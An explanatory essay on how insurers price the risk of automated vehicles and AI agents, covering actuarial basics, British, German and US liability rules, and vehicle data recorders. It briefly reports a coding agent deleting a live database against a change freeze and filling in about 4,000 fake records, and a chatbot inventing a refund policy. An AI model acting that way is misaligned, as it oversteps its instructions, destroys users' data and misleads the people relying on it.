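# What compulsory insurance for automated vehicles shows about pricing the risk of AI agents

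## How insurers price a risk, and why self-driving cars are compared with AI agents

Most places that allow self-driving cars on public roads require somebody to insure them, so insurers have had to price the harm that software does while nobody is steering. Businesses are now handing work to AI agents, software that can edit a company's files or move its money without a person approving each step. Underwriters (the people at an insurer who decide which risks to take and at what price) now have to price the harm these agents do, with much less information. How far cars can guide them is an open question, as is whether pricing agents would produce measurements of risk that anybody outside the insurance company could use.

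### The vocabulary

Liability insurance pays for harm the policyholder does to somebody else, and usually for legal costs too. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses. If a driver hits a cyclist, the driver's liability cover pays the cyclist's hospital bill, and first-party cover, if the driver bought any, pays for the dented bonnet. Compulsory insurance is liability cover that the law requires before an activity may take place. The usual reason for requiring it is that victims like the cyclist have no say in who injures them or how much money that person has. US states set minimum requirements for cars, and these still apply to vehicles with automated systems, according to Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes*. A policy pays only up to its limit, and a bad injury can cost more than that.

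The other terms come from actuaries, who estimate an insurer's future losses from its past ones. A claim is a demand for payment under a policy, and a loss is the amount the insurer pays or owes on that claim. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, distinguishes the two terms, though actuaries sometimes use them interchangeably in conversation. An exposure unit is the unit an insurer measures losses against, such as one house for one year in home insurance or, typically, a hundred dollars of annual payroll in US workers' compensation. For cars it can be a year of cover or a mile driven.

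Claim frequency is the number of claims per exposure unit. A single mile produces almost no claims, so actuaries scale the figure up. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2001), a professional body for actuaries, gives the formula as

F = k × C / E

where C is the number of claims, E is the exposure and k is a convenient multiple. With k at one million, 300 claims over 100 million miles make a frequency of 3 claims per million miles. Severity is the average loss per claim. In an example from Werner and Modlin, 7,500 claims cost $18.75 million, so the severity is $2,500. Some people report their claims months after the accident, and a frequency that an actuary works out too early will come out too low.

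Actuaries treat frequency and severity separately because the two can move in opposite directions. Automatic emergency braking prevents crashes, but the cameras and sensors it uses make a car more expensive to repair. Axios reported that the average repair cost more than $4,700, up over 96% since 2009, partly because of electric cars.

### Building a premium

Most sellers know their costs before they set a price, but an insurer has to estimate them because it promises to pay for events that may or may not happen over the coming year. Werner and Modlin base all of insurance pricing on the requirement that the premium cover expected losses and expenses and still leave the insurer's target profit.

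A hypothetical car drives 15,000 miles a year, and cars in its class have 3 claims per million miles, at $5,000 per claim.

- Expected claims in the year: 3 ÷ 1,000,000 × 15,000 = 0.045
- Expected loss: 0.045 × $5,000 = $225

In any one year most such cars will cost the insurer nothing, and about one in 22 will cost it $5,000. The $225 is the average. To this the insurer adds its expenses (staff, commissions, the handling of claims), say $60, and a charge for uncertainty, say $15, which makes $300. If it wants 4% of the premium as profit it divides by 0.96, and the customer pays $312.50. In general:

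premium = (expected loss + expenses + charge for uncertainty) ÷ (1 − profit share)

The charge for uncertainty is what makes new technologies expensive to insure, and it covers two things. The first is bad luck. An insurer with 100 of these cars expects 4.5 claims a year, but in about one year out of 25 it will get nine or more, at least double that number. With 100,000 cars, claims practically never reach double the expected number. These figures assume that one car's crash doesn't make another's more likely, which is a fair assumption for human drivers but a weaker one for cars that all run the same software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how insurers might cover AI agents, explains that an insurer must hold more capital in reserve for the more variable of two risks with the same expected loss, and that the customer pays for that capital.

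The insurer also may not know the true claim rate. Suppose the figure of 3 claims per million miles comes from three claims over one million miles. If claims arrive independently and at a steady rate, the usual 95% range for the true frequency runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per million miles, so the expected loss on the car could be anything from $46 to $658. If the same figure comes from 300 claims over 100 million miles, the range for the expected loss narrows to between $200 and $252. The best estimate is $225 in both cases, but an insurer would be foolish to charge the same price for both.

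Customers also respond to prices. Suppose half the drivers in the class are careful and cost the insurer an average of $100 a year, while the other half are careless and cost $350. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone for an expected loss of $225. Careful drivers then buy less cover or leave while careless ones stay, so the average cost rises towards $350, a process called adverse selection. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because somebody else bears the loss, and insurers limit it by making the customer pay the first part of each loss. Recovery, which lawyers call subrogation, allows an insurer that has paid a victim to reclaim the money from whoever was at fault, such as the maker of a defective brake.

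### Automated vehicles and AI agents

An automated vehicle can drive itself for at least part of a journey without a human watching the road. This definition excludes driver assistance, such as the hands-free motorway systems that Axios describes, which steer the car but require the driver to keep paying attention. Insurers can go on pricing those drivers by their behaviour, past accidents and traffic offences. Once nobody has to watch the road, that record no longer describes what is driving the car, and liability will probably shift towards the manufacturer or the software supplier. The two kinds of car will be easy to confuse, since, according to one forecast, more than half of new US cars will offer hands-free driving by 2028.

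An AI agent is a system built on a large language model (a model that learns from huge amounts of text) that plans and takes actions with little or no human approval of each step. Trout and colleagues give placing orders, moving funds and modifying software as examples. Two of the cases they list show how an agent differs from a chatbot, which returns an answer and waits for the next question. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. That harm came about because a person believed the answer. A coding agent from the software company Replit did harm directly when it deleted a live database and filled in about 4,000 fake records, despite instructions to freeze all changes.

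Up to three businesses are involved in an agent of this kind. A provider supplies the underlying model, a developer builds the agent on it, and a deployer puts the agent into use. They can be the same company, but often they are not.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reached its fourteenth city in September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that by mid-October anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail one of its cars. In California alone, the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator figures reported by Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty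 Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove. That matters for the choice of exposure unit, because an empty car cannot injure a passenger but can still hit a pedestrian, and claims per ride would look worse than claims per mile if the share of empty driving rose.

The scale of agent use is harder to state. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li cites a survey of 900 executives suggesting that more than 68% of organisations would have autonomous or semi-autonomous agents in their core operations by 2026. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most capable AI models grew by over 300% in 2025. An insurer would want to know how many tasks agents carry out, but figures like these only track adoption.

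Most of this activity has no insurance designed for it. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence on AI risk, told Hinton (2026) for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026 was in policies that neither mention nor price it. Insurers have begun to write AI exclusions.

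### Why people compare the two

Self-driving cars and AI agents both act without a human deciding each step, so an insurer learns little from any one person's record. Some of the losses also fall on outsiders who never agreed to the risk, such as a pedestrian hit by a car. For agents, Li gives a hypothetical example in which one working for a claims adjuster misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. Li sees no serious dispute over the basic law, which does not treat agents as legal persons and attributes their acts to their owners. The price of the risk remains unsettled because agents leave a thin audit trail and can behave differently when given the same task twice.

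Trout and colleagues take the comparison furthest. Their formula for an agent premium starts from the same product of severity, probability and exposure as the car premium, with the volume of AI use in place of miles. They also went looking for "the analog of deaths-per-vehicle-mile-traveled for AI" and did not get it. The public data on incidents and on usage measure such different things, Trout and colleagues concluded, that nobody can combine them into a single rate. (Several of the authors, the lead author among them, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such a market. They report the failure all the same.)

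The obvious weak point in the comparison is the exposure unit. A mile driven in a city centre carries a different risk from a mile driven in a desert, but miles differ less than the things agents do. One call to a language model counts the same for a start-up's coding agent, which might wipe out the firm's own code, as for a bank's voice agent, which might give thousands of customers bad financial advice.

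### Five tests of a usable measurement

An insurer can set a price without having measured the risk well, and even a well-founded price is a poor measure of risk for anyone else. The $312.50 premium combines claim frequency, claim severity, office costs, a margin for caution, and profit. Competition between insurers can lower it even when the cars are no safer. A regulator, or a hospital choosing between two AI agents, could not work out the rate of 3 claims per million miles from the premium. They would need the underlying measurement, which would have to pass five tests to be useful to them.

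1. **It is a rate per exposure unit.** A bare count of incidents goes up with use even when each system is getting safer. Cars already have such rates: TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers.

2. **It states its uncertainty.** Three claims per million miles is a different finding when it rests on three claims than when it rests on 300.

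3. **It separates safer systems from less safe ones.** An industry average does nothing against adverse selection. Two voice agents that handle financial advice may look much the same on an application form, as Trout and colleagues point out, while only one of them has strong output filters and a human to take over.

4. **It stays valid for the system now in use.** Carmakers change a car's software remotely and often. Agents change faster still: the length of task they can finish on their own is doubling roughly every four months, by the estimate Trout and colleagues use, so last year's claims may describe a system that nobody runs any more.

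5. **Outsiders can check it.** Unless a regulation or an industry standard makes them share, carmakers control the vehicle logs, as Axios notes. Insurers, for their part, can profit from loss data that their rivals lack. A figure from either may be right, but the public has to take it on trust.

Meeting one test can make another harder to meet. Suppose the 300 claims over 100 million miles come from ten successive versions of the software, each driven for an equal share of the miles. An insurer that wants a rate for the newest version alone has only about 30 claims to use, and its 95% range widens from roughly 2.7–3.4 claims per million miles to 2.0–4.3. Pooling all ten versions restores the narrower range, but most of the data then comes from software no longer on the road.

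## Deciding who must insure and who finally pays

An insurer cannot price a risk until it knows whose risk it is. For ordinary cars in Britain this is simple, because the driver's compulsory policy pays a victim who can show that the driver was careless.

A policy that covers the driver's liability stops working when there is no driver. If software was steering and the law allowed the person in the front seat to read a book, that person has probably not been careless, so the policy pays nothing. The Estonian lawyers Luik and Kinkar (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability* that some vehicles in the EU could fall outside compulsory motor insurance for this reason. The victim could still sue the manufacturer, but an injured pedestrian is in no position to prove a fault in a car's software.

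Britain, Germany and the US states have closed this gap in different ways. The choice affects more people than the victim, because it also determines whose premium goes up after a crash.

### Great Britain: the insurer pays first

The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable for the damage when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, even if the vehicle was only a partial cause. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The person who would otherwise have been driving can also claim for injuries, which ordinary compulsory cover does not allow.

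Damage means death, injury and harm to property. It excludes the vehicle itself, goods it carries for payment, and property in the insured person's custody. The insurer can add only two exceptions to the policy, one for forbidden software alterations and one for safety-critical software updates that the insured person should have installed but did not. An owner who ignored such an update and got hurt may receive nothing. If the same car hit a cyclist, the insurer would still have to pay the cyclist, but could then reclaim the money from the owner as far as the policy allows.

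Once the insurer has paid the victim, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent. To recover the money, the insurer must prove negligence or a defect, as the victim would have had to do without the 2018 Act. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on how to complete the British rules, gives two likely targets for such claims: another driver who was at fault, and the vehicle's producer under product liability law. An insurer that recovers more than it paid owes the difference to the victim.

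All this depends on the vehicle being insured. When an uninsured human driver injures somebody, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund through a levy, pays the victim. When an uninsured automated vehicle injures somebody, there may be no liable driver whose debt the Bureau can settle. The 2018 Act makes the owner pay only if the owner is exempt from compulsory insurance, as some public bodies are. The Department for Transport was working with the Bureau on a way to compensate these victims. If the Bureau pays, the cost will fall on every insured motorist, including people who still do their own driving.

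### The two responsible companies

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds two regulated roles for companies. The Secretary of State must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, after deciding that a particular feature can drive it safely and legally in particular places and circumstances. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), which will usually be the carmaker or the software developer and has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to that standard. Where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, a licensed no-user-in-charge operator must also oversee the journey, and detect and respond to problems. A driverless taxi would need both, though one company could fill both roles.

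The ASDE and the operator must each be of good repute and good financial standing. The Department for Transport has suggested that a regulator might look at a company's business insurance, which would be separate from the motor policy, when it assesses that financial standing. The department expects the registered keeper to be responsible for the motor policy if the car still needs somebody who can take over, and the operator to be responsible for it in a driverless fleet. The private owner of a driverless car might have to arrange the motor policy even though a licensed operator oversees the journeys.

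Most of this has no practical legal effect yet. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's July briefing, and Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* list when parts of the 2024 Act took effect or will take effect.

| Rules | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 Act, Part 1 | Insurer pays the victim, then seeks recovery | In force since 21 April 2021, for listed vehicles |
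| 2024 Act, sections 55 and 56 | Offences of tampering with vehicles extend to software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| 2024 Act, Part 5 | Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| 2024 Act, section 78 | Only listed or authorised vehicles may be marketed as "self-driving" | Regulations apply from 7 January 2027 |
| 2024 Act, Part 1 | Authorisation, the ASDE, operator licensing | Not in force as of June 2026 |

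Part 1 of the 2024 Act has to wait for the Statement of Safety Principles. Under the official text, updated to June 2026, the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement takes effect, and without authorised vehicles there can be no ASDEs. The government consulted on a draft of the statement until 9 September.

For now, the insurer-pays-first rule covers only vehicles on a list that the Secretary of State keeps under the 2018 Act. Authorisation will replace the list when Part 1 of the 2024 Act takes effect. Until then, a driverless taxi with a permit to carry passengers could fall outside the rule, because the permit does not put it on the list.

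Britain's best-known self-driving service uses neither route. Uber and the British software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, as Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. The cars are legally ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver sits at the wheel and is responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. At that time, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process for removing that driver. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted in October that fully driverless passenger services had yet to launch anywhere in Europe. The British scheme, though carefully designed, has therefore handled almost no claims.

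### Germany and the United States

Germany needed less new law because section 7 of its Road Traffic Act already made the keeper of a vehicle (roughly, the person or company that runs it at their own expense) liable for the injuries it causes, whether or not anyone was careless. The only general exception is force majeure. It therefore makes little difference to the victim whether a person or a computer was driving, and the victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

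In 2021 Germany amended the Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres. The keeper must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. The supervisor's role resembles that of the British operator, but the operator is a licensed company, while the supervisor is an individual who is liable only for personal fault. The law limits the keeper's no-fault liability for injuries to €10 million per accident when an automated system was driving, twice the usual limit.

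California puts the duty on the manufacturer. Section 38750 of its Vehicle Code, passed in 2012, requires a manufacturer to show that it can pay $5 million before it tests automated vehicles on public roads, and to maintain that sum when it deploys them. A company that fits its own driving system to somebody else's car also counts as a manufacturer. From July 2026, a 2024 amendment also lets police send the manufacturer a notice when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law.

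The $5 million is much more than the $30,000 that California requires ordinary drivers to carry for one person's injuries. But it only shows that money is available. A victim who cannot reach a settlement still has to prove negligence or a defect, as in any other American injury case. A manufacturer may also meet the requirement with a bond or by insuring itself. If it insures itself, no underwriter sets a price, so a large company can have a strong financial reason to avoid crashes even if no outsider has measured its risk.

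Texas requires less. It treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for the purposes of traffic law, but the car needs only the same liability cover as any other, which is also $30,000 for one person's injuries.

### One collision under the British scheme

Suppose the 2024 Act is fully in force. A fleet company runs 200 driverless taxis in Leeds, holds the operator's licence and buys the motor insurance. A separate software company is the ASDE. One night a taxi turns across the path of a cyclist, whose injuries come to £400,000. The cyclist had no lights, and a court would reduce the damages by a quarter for that. The motor insurer owes £300,000, and pays it without anyone having established why the taxi turned. (All the sums here are invented.)

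The insurer suspects the software. To recover its money, it must prove that the product was defective or that the software company was negligent. Showing that the company is the ASDE is not enough, because neither Act makes a company liable to a victim on that basis alone. The 2024 Act enforces the ASDE's duties through fines, compliance notices and the loss of authorisation. The insurer could also claim against the maker of a faulty sensor or a garage that failed to clean one.

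The insurer expects to spend £90,000 on lawyers and software experts and thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. In England the loser normally pays a large part of the winner's costs, say £60,000.

- If it wins, it gains £300,000 + £60,000 − £90,000 = £270,000.
- If it loses, it is down £90,000 + £60,000 = £150,000.
- On average it gains 0.6 × £270,000 − 0.4 × £150,000 = £102,000.

So it sues. If the cyclist's claim had been £40,000, the same calculation would have given an average loss of £54,000, and the insurer would have let the matter drop. With these costs and a chance *p* of winning, a claim is worth pursuing only if it is larger than

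£30,000 + £150,000 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

At 60% the threshold is £130,000. If good vehicle records raised the chance of winning to 90%, it would fall to about £47,000.

Most collisions lead to small claims. Suppose the fleet also has ten claims of £40,000 in the same year, all caused by the same software. The year's claims total £700,000, or £3,500 per taxi. If the insurer wins its case over the cyclist, its net cost falls to £430,000, or £2,150 per taxi. The software company then pays £300,000 in damages and some legal costs, but the motor insurer still bears the £400,000 of smaller claims. At renewal the insurer will raise the fleet company's premium, although the fleet company has no access to the software.

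A premium works as a price signal if it rises for the party that could have prevented the loss. Here most of the increase falls on the wrong company. The ASDE bears all of it only if it also runs the fleet or has agreed by contract to reimburse the fleet company. A fleet company with 200 taxis and a choice of suppliers might negotiate such a contract, but somebody who owns one car would not. Insurers and carmakers could also agree to settle small claims in bulk, which would avoid the cost of fighting each one.

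For a private owner, the consequences depend on whether the car was driving itself. The Department for Transport explains that if the system was off, the owner claims on the policy in the usual way, pays the excess and loses any no-claims discount. If the system was on, the insurer pays for an accident the car caused, and may try to recover the money from the ASDE or the manufacturer. It would be odd to count an accident the software caused against the owner's personal record. But if many cars of that model crash and the insurer seldom recovers the money, it will have to charge every owner of that model more.

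Naming an ASDE could still help insurers work out a separate claim rate for each driving system. A public register will record the ASDE for each authorisation, so insurers could sort claims by ASDE even when they come from hundreds of different policyholders. Insurers would need to pool their claims data, since many of them may cover cars that run the same company's software.

Luik and Kinkar argue for extending existing motor insurance to cover software failures and hacking, rather than requiring producers to buy a second policy, because they want to avoid parallel compensation systems. With two policies, an injured person might have to find out whether a bad sensor, a programming error or a hacker caused the crash before knowing which insurer to claim from.

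### An agent deletes a database

A hosting company keeps databases for small businesses. One of its employees asks an AI agent to clear out old test records. The agent also has credentials for the live databases, mistakes one of them for a test copy and deletes it. The database belonged to an online retailer, which spends £50,000 rebuilding it and loses £150,000 in sales. The hosting company is the deployer and its employee is the user. A software firm developed the agent using a model it rents from a model provider.

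No law obliges any of them to carry insurance for this, so no insurer has to pay the retailer first. The retailer has to start with the hosting company, the only one it has a contract with. That contract limits the hosting company's liability to a year's fees, or £24,000. The hosting company's contract with the agent developer similarly limits the developer's liability to £6,000. The model provider disclaims responsibility for the model's output in its contract with the developer, and £6,000 is too little to justify a lawsuit anyway.

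| Party | What it could have done | Share of the £200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Kept its own backup | £176,000 |
| Hosting company (deployer) | Withheld the live credentials | £18,000 |
| Agent developer | Required confirmation before deletion | £6,000 |
| Model provider | Trained a more careful model | £0 |
| Employee (user) | Named the exact records to delete | £0 |

Under these contracts, the party with the least influence over the agent bears 88% of the loss. The 2018 Act would have forbidden something similar for cars, because an insurer's liability under it cannot be limited "by a term of an insurance policy or in any other way" apart from the software exceptions. An English court can, however, strike down a limit in a business's standard terms if it is unreasonable. If the retailer persuaded a court to do that, the hosting company would owe the full £200,000, could pass on £6,000,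 and would be left with £194,000. An underwriter pricing the hosting company's cover therefore has to guess whether a court would uphold the limit, which determines whether the company's liability for this accident is £24,000 or £200,000.

Existing law offers two other ways to shift the loss. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If the employee was careless in giving the agent the job, the hosting company is liable for that carelessness. The doctrine is harder to apply to the agent's own mistake, because an agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong. A court would probably look for a human failing instead, such as the decision to hand over the live credentials.

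Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, whether or not it was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The developer of an agent can be liable as its manufacturer, and the provider of the model inside it as the manufacturer of a defective component. Neither can use a disclaimer to avoid this liability. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the product was defective if the claimant shows that this is likely.

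This does not help the retailer, because the directive does not cover its loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It also excludes lost income that does not result from one of the covered harms. If a home assistant wiped a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them, but a business that lost its customer records because the same model made the same mistake would have to rely on its contracts.

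(The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs defective products. The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI on grounds of fault, but withdrew it in 2025.)

### Borrowing the British allocation

The think tank Interface has proposed using the British rules as a model for agents. In *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), which Interface published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, responsibility moves from users to developers as users lose control. The scale runs from Level 1, where an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, to Level 5, where it decides and acts with minimal human involvement. "Developers" includes everyone who builds the model or the software around it. They would often be jointly responsible, so a victim would not have to work out which of them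 made the mistake. Insurers would compensate victims promptly and then seek reimbursement.

Interface's summary has responsibility starting to move at Level 3, but its main text leaves Levels 1 to 3 with the user. Many current products let an agent work alone but require approval before risky steps, so where the line falls could affect a good deal of business. Interface also describes the British Acts as working by levels of autonomy, but the 2024 Act uses a simpler test of whether a feature is authorised and whether it is engaged at the time. That is a large part of why a motor insurer could pay quickly. If liability depended on five levels, the insurer and the developer could argue about the level after every loss, and Interface concedes that there is no settled way to measure an agent's autonomy.

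Copying the 2018 Act word for word would not help the retailer much. The Act covers injury and damage to property, so it would be hard to claim for the lost sales. It also excludes property in the insured person's custody, and the hosting company, as the insured, had custody of the database.

Even if the definition of damage were widened, the insurer would struggle to recover what it paid. A British motor insurer can pursue only those who were liable to the victim. Under the same rule, the hosting company's insurer would pay £200,000 and gain almost no right to recover it through the retailer, because the retailer has no contract with the agent developer or the model provider, and English courts seldom allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. The insurer could claim under the hosting company's contract with the developer, but only for £6,000. To shift more of the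 cost to the developer or the model provider, legislators would have to change who is liable for financial loss or override the limits in the contracts. Such changes are less necessary for cars, because people injured by a defective car can already claim against its maker.

The more basic objection is that a car has one authorised driving system and an agent has nothing equivalent. The British authorities will assess a particular feature in particular places, and one company will be responsible for keeping it safe there. With an agent, the provider might update the model, the developer might add a tool and the deployer might rewrite the instructions, all within days. A user might then ask for something none of them expected. If the agent deletes the database, no company will have tested the combination that caused it. Agents can also pass work to other companies' agents, which increases the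 number of companies that might be at fault. Interface accepts that the comparison is weaker because no authority approves agents before people use them.

Cars have long supply chains too. An ASDE may buy its sensors, maps and chips from different firms. The Department for Transport expects some operators to contract out maintenance, data management or even remote operations, but would still hold the operator responsible. A car seems to have one responsible party partly because the law picks one. The law could do the same for agents by naming whoever controls the agent's permissions. An agent needs credentials to delete a database, and in the example the hosting company issued them. A retailer could identify that company before anything went wrong, without knowing which model the agent ran on.

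I think this reply works for deciding who should hold the policy, at least when the deployer is a business. German law is a useful precedent. It chose the vehicle's keeper because the keeper is easy to find and able to insure, and it leaves fault to be decided later. Whether the law should require deployers to buy such cover is a separate question.

It is less convincing as a way to get the price signal to the parties who can reduce the risk. Suppose the agent confuses live and test databases once in 10,000 tasks, and the hosting company gives it 50,000 tasks a year, so it makes five mistakes. If the agent can reach only test databases, each mistake costs perhaps £500, and the year's loss is £2,500. If it can reach live ones, a single mistake can cost £200,000. The hosting company controls which databases the agent can reach, and a higher premium would give it a good reason to restrict the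 agent's credentials. But only the developer and the model provider can do much about the number of mistakes, and if they halved it, the saving would go to the hosting company and its insurer. The developer and the model provider would benefit only if deployers could see the improvement and chose their products because of it.

Naming the permission-holder also works badly for consumers. Someone who clicks "allow" to give an agent access to an email account formally controls its permissions, but may have little idea what could happen. Interface would keep some responsibility on users to limit moral hazard, which seems fair when a user ignores a clear warning. In most other cases the developer is the better choice, because it decided what access to ask for and which actions would need a second click.

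## Getting the records needed to settle and price claims

The insurer of the Leeds taxi could pay the cyclist without knowing why the taxi turned, but it had to know that the taxi was driving itself. In an ordinary claim, an insurer would ask the driver. The Department for Transport notes that people in a self-driving car may not be watching the road, and that a driverless taxi on its way to a pick-up has nobody in it. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering standard for vehicle recorders, says the driving system could then be the only source of information about a collision.

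### What the car records

Some cars already have to carry a recorder for this purpose. Regulation 157 of the UNECE, the UN commission where countries negotiate international vehicle rules, requires one in cars with automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive the car on motorway-type roads while the driver stays in the seat, ready to take over. The recorder must store a short entry for each event on a specified list, with the date, the time to the second and, where one applies, the reason for the event.

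| Entry | What it can settle in a claim |
|---|---|
| Self-driving switched on or off, and how | Whether the software or the person was driving |
| Request for the driver to take over | Whether the driver had any warning |
| Driver steers, brakes or accelerates | Whether the driver took control before the crash |
| Emergency manoeuvre starts or ends | Whether and when the system reacted |
| Collision detected | Which moment to examine |
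| Severe failure of the system or vehicle | Whether to suspect a broken part |

An investigator must also be able to tell which software version was running. In Britain, the version could decide whether an injured owner who skipped a safety-critical update gets any money.

The car can switch to self-driving only if the recorder is working. The data must survive a serious crash and a loss of power, and the manufacturer must protect it against tampering. But the clock may be wrong by a second, and a car at 70 mph covers 31 metres in that time. If the driver grabbed the wheel just before the impact, the data will show the order of events but may not show whether the driver had time to avoid the crash.

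Finding the cause requires more detailed data. The UN guidelines for the next generation of recorders add what the Department for Transport calls time-series data, which the car saves around a collision or similar event. This data is likely to include sensor data, the car's motion, and the braking, acceleration and steering that the software requested. In the Leeds case, if the software requested hard braking and the taxi did not slow down, the insurer would suspect the brakes. If the cameras had a clear view of the cyclist and the software requested nothing, the insurer would suspect the software. If mud covered the lens, the insurer would talk to the garage. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require camera images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it.

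Many ordinary cars already have a separate event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and airbag deployment for a short period around a crash. Such a recorder would probably not have saved data from the Leeds collision. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government that these recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, and that hitting a cyclist may not set them off.

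Chen and Hynd also write that a record showing the system was in control would establish that the manufacturer or the ASDE was legally liable. In a British civil claim, that record would not be enough, because the insurer would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

The new UN rules cover automated driving in general, including cars with no driver. UN News (2026) reported that vehicles will need a data storage system that makes safety-relevant data available for oversight. Countries approved the rules in June 2026 in separate votes under two international agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* described the vote under the older, 1958 agreement as unanimous. The rules are not in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object to what will become Regulation 185. Unless more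 than a fifth of them object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027.

Neither set of rules gives an insurer a right to see the data. Regulation 157 leaves access to national law, and the carmakers' association OICA was already complaining about the result in 2022. OICA's *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) noted that some countries also wanted cars to store extra items such as location. Insurers in Britain want location too, and say that German law already requires it. The draft UN rules would attach a location to every entry, which would help in a dispute over whether the car was on a road where it was allowed to drive itself.

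### How long to keep it, and who may see it

A full recorder overwrites its oldest entries. A note to Regulation 157 estimates that 2,500 entries correspond to about six months of use. An injured person in England normally has three years to bring a claim, so the car could erase the relevant entries before the claim is brought unless somebody copies them.

The Law Commissions, official bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, recommended keeping the data for 39 months. That allows three years to make a claim and three months to retrieve the data and respond. They also recommended a legal duty on whoever controls the data to disclose it to insurers when they need it to decide a claim fairly and accurately.

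The 2024 Act allows the government to include rules on sharing data with insurers in vehicle authorisations and operator licences, but the Act itself imposes none. The call for evidence of December 2025 left open whether to require disclosure and how long data must be kept. The Department for Transport accepted the recommendation on disclosure but promised only to "consider" making it mandatory. It was also considering the 39-month retention period, and worried about the cost of storage, data security and energy use.

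The cost of storage is a weak objection to keeping the short entries. By the UN's estimate, 39 months of use would produce about 16,000 entries. If each takes up 100 characters, they would total 1.6 megabytes, less than many phone photographs. Camera images take up far more space, but the car needs to keep only those from around the time of a collision or similar event.

Keeping the data for 39 months is not long enough for some victims. In England, the three-year period for suing doesn't start until an injured child turns 18. A ten-year-old hit by a self-driving car could therefore sue up to 11 years later, long after the manufacturer had deleted the data. An insurer that hears about the accident promptly can ask for a copy and keep it, but without a duty to disclose, the manufacturer could refuse.

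The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026, and the Welsh Government (2025) page lists the responses as under review. GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* reported plans for a further consultation in the second half of the year. In the meantime, insurers have to rely on contracts. A policy could require the owner to agree to data sharing, but the insurer would still need an agreement with the company that holds the data. The Vehicle Certification Agency's guidance, *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, requires manufacturers that want a lane-keeping car on Britain's list of self-driving vehicles to explain how to download the recorder's data and how long they keep it.

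### Settling a claim, finding the cause and setting a price

Insurers want the data for three purposes, and manufacturers object to some more than others. The first is to settle a claim after a self-driving car has hit somebody. A few entries in the record will usually show whether the self-driving system was on. According to the Department for Transport, manufacturers have generally supported sharing data for this purpose, as long as the amount is proportionate.

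Finding the cause of an accident can require data from a car that hit nothing. Suppose a self-driving car brakes sharply for no good reason, and the van behind it swerves into a motorcyclist. The van's insurer would like to blame the self-driving car, but that car's owner has no contract with the insurer and may not know that an accident happened. If nobody noted the number plate, the insurer would need the manufacturer to search for every car that was on that road at that minute, which would reveal where many uninvolved people were. The self-driving car also may not have saved any detailed data, because it detected no collision.

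The third purpose is pricing. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 cars of one model, which together drive 20 million miles a year, and pays 12 claims that year for crashes that happened while the system was driving. The frequency is 3 claims per million self-driven miles if the system drove 20% of the miles, and 0.75 if it drove 80%. The insurer can't tell a good system from one four times worse unless it knows what share of the miles the system drove. The car logs every activation and deactivation, so the manufacturer could probably work this out.

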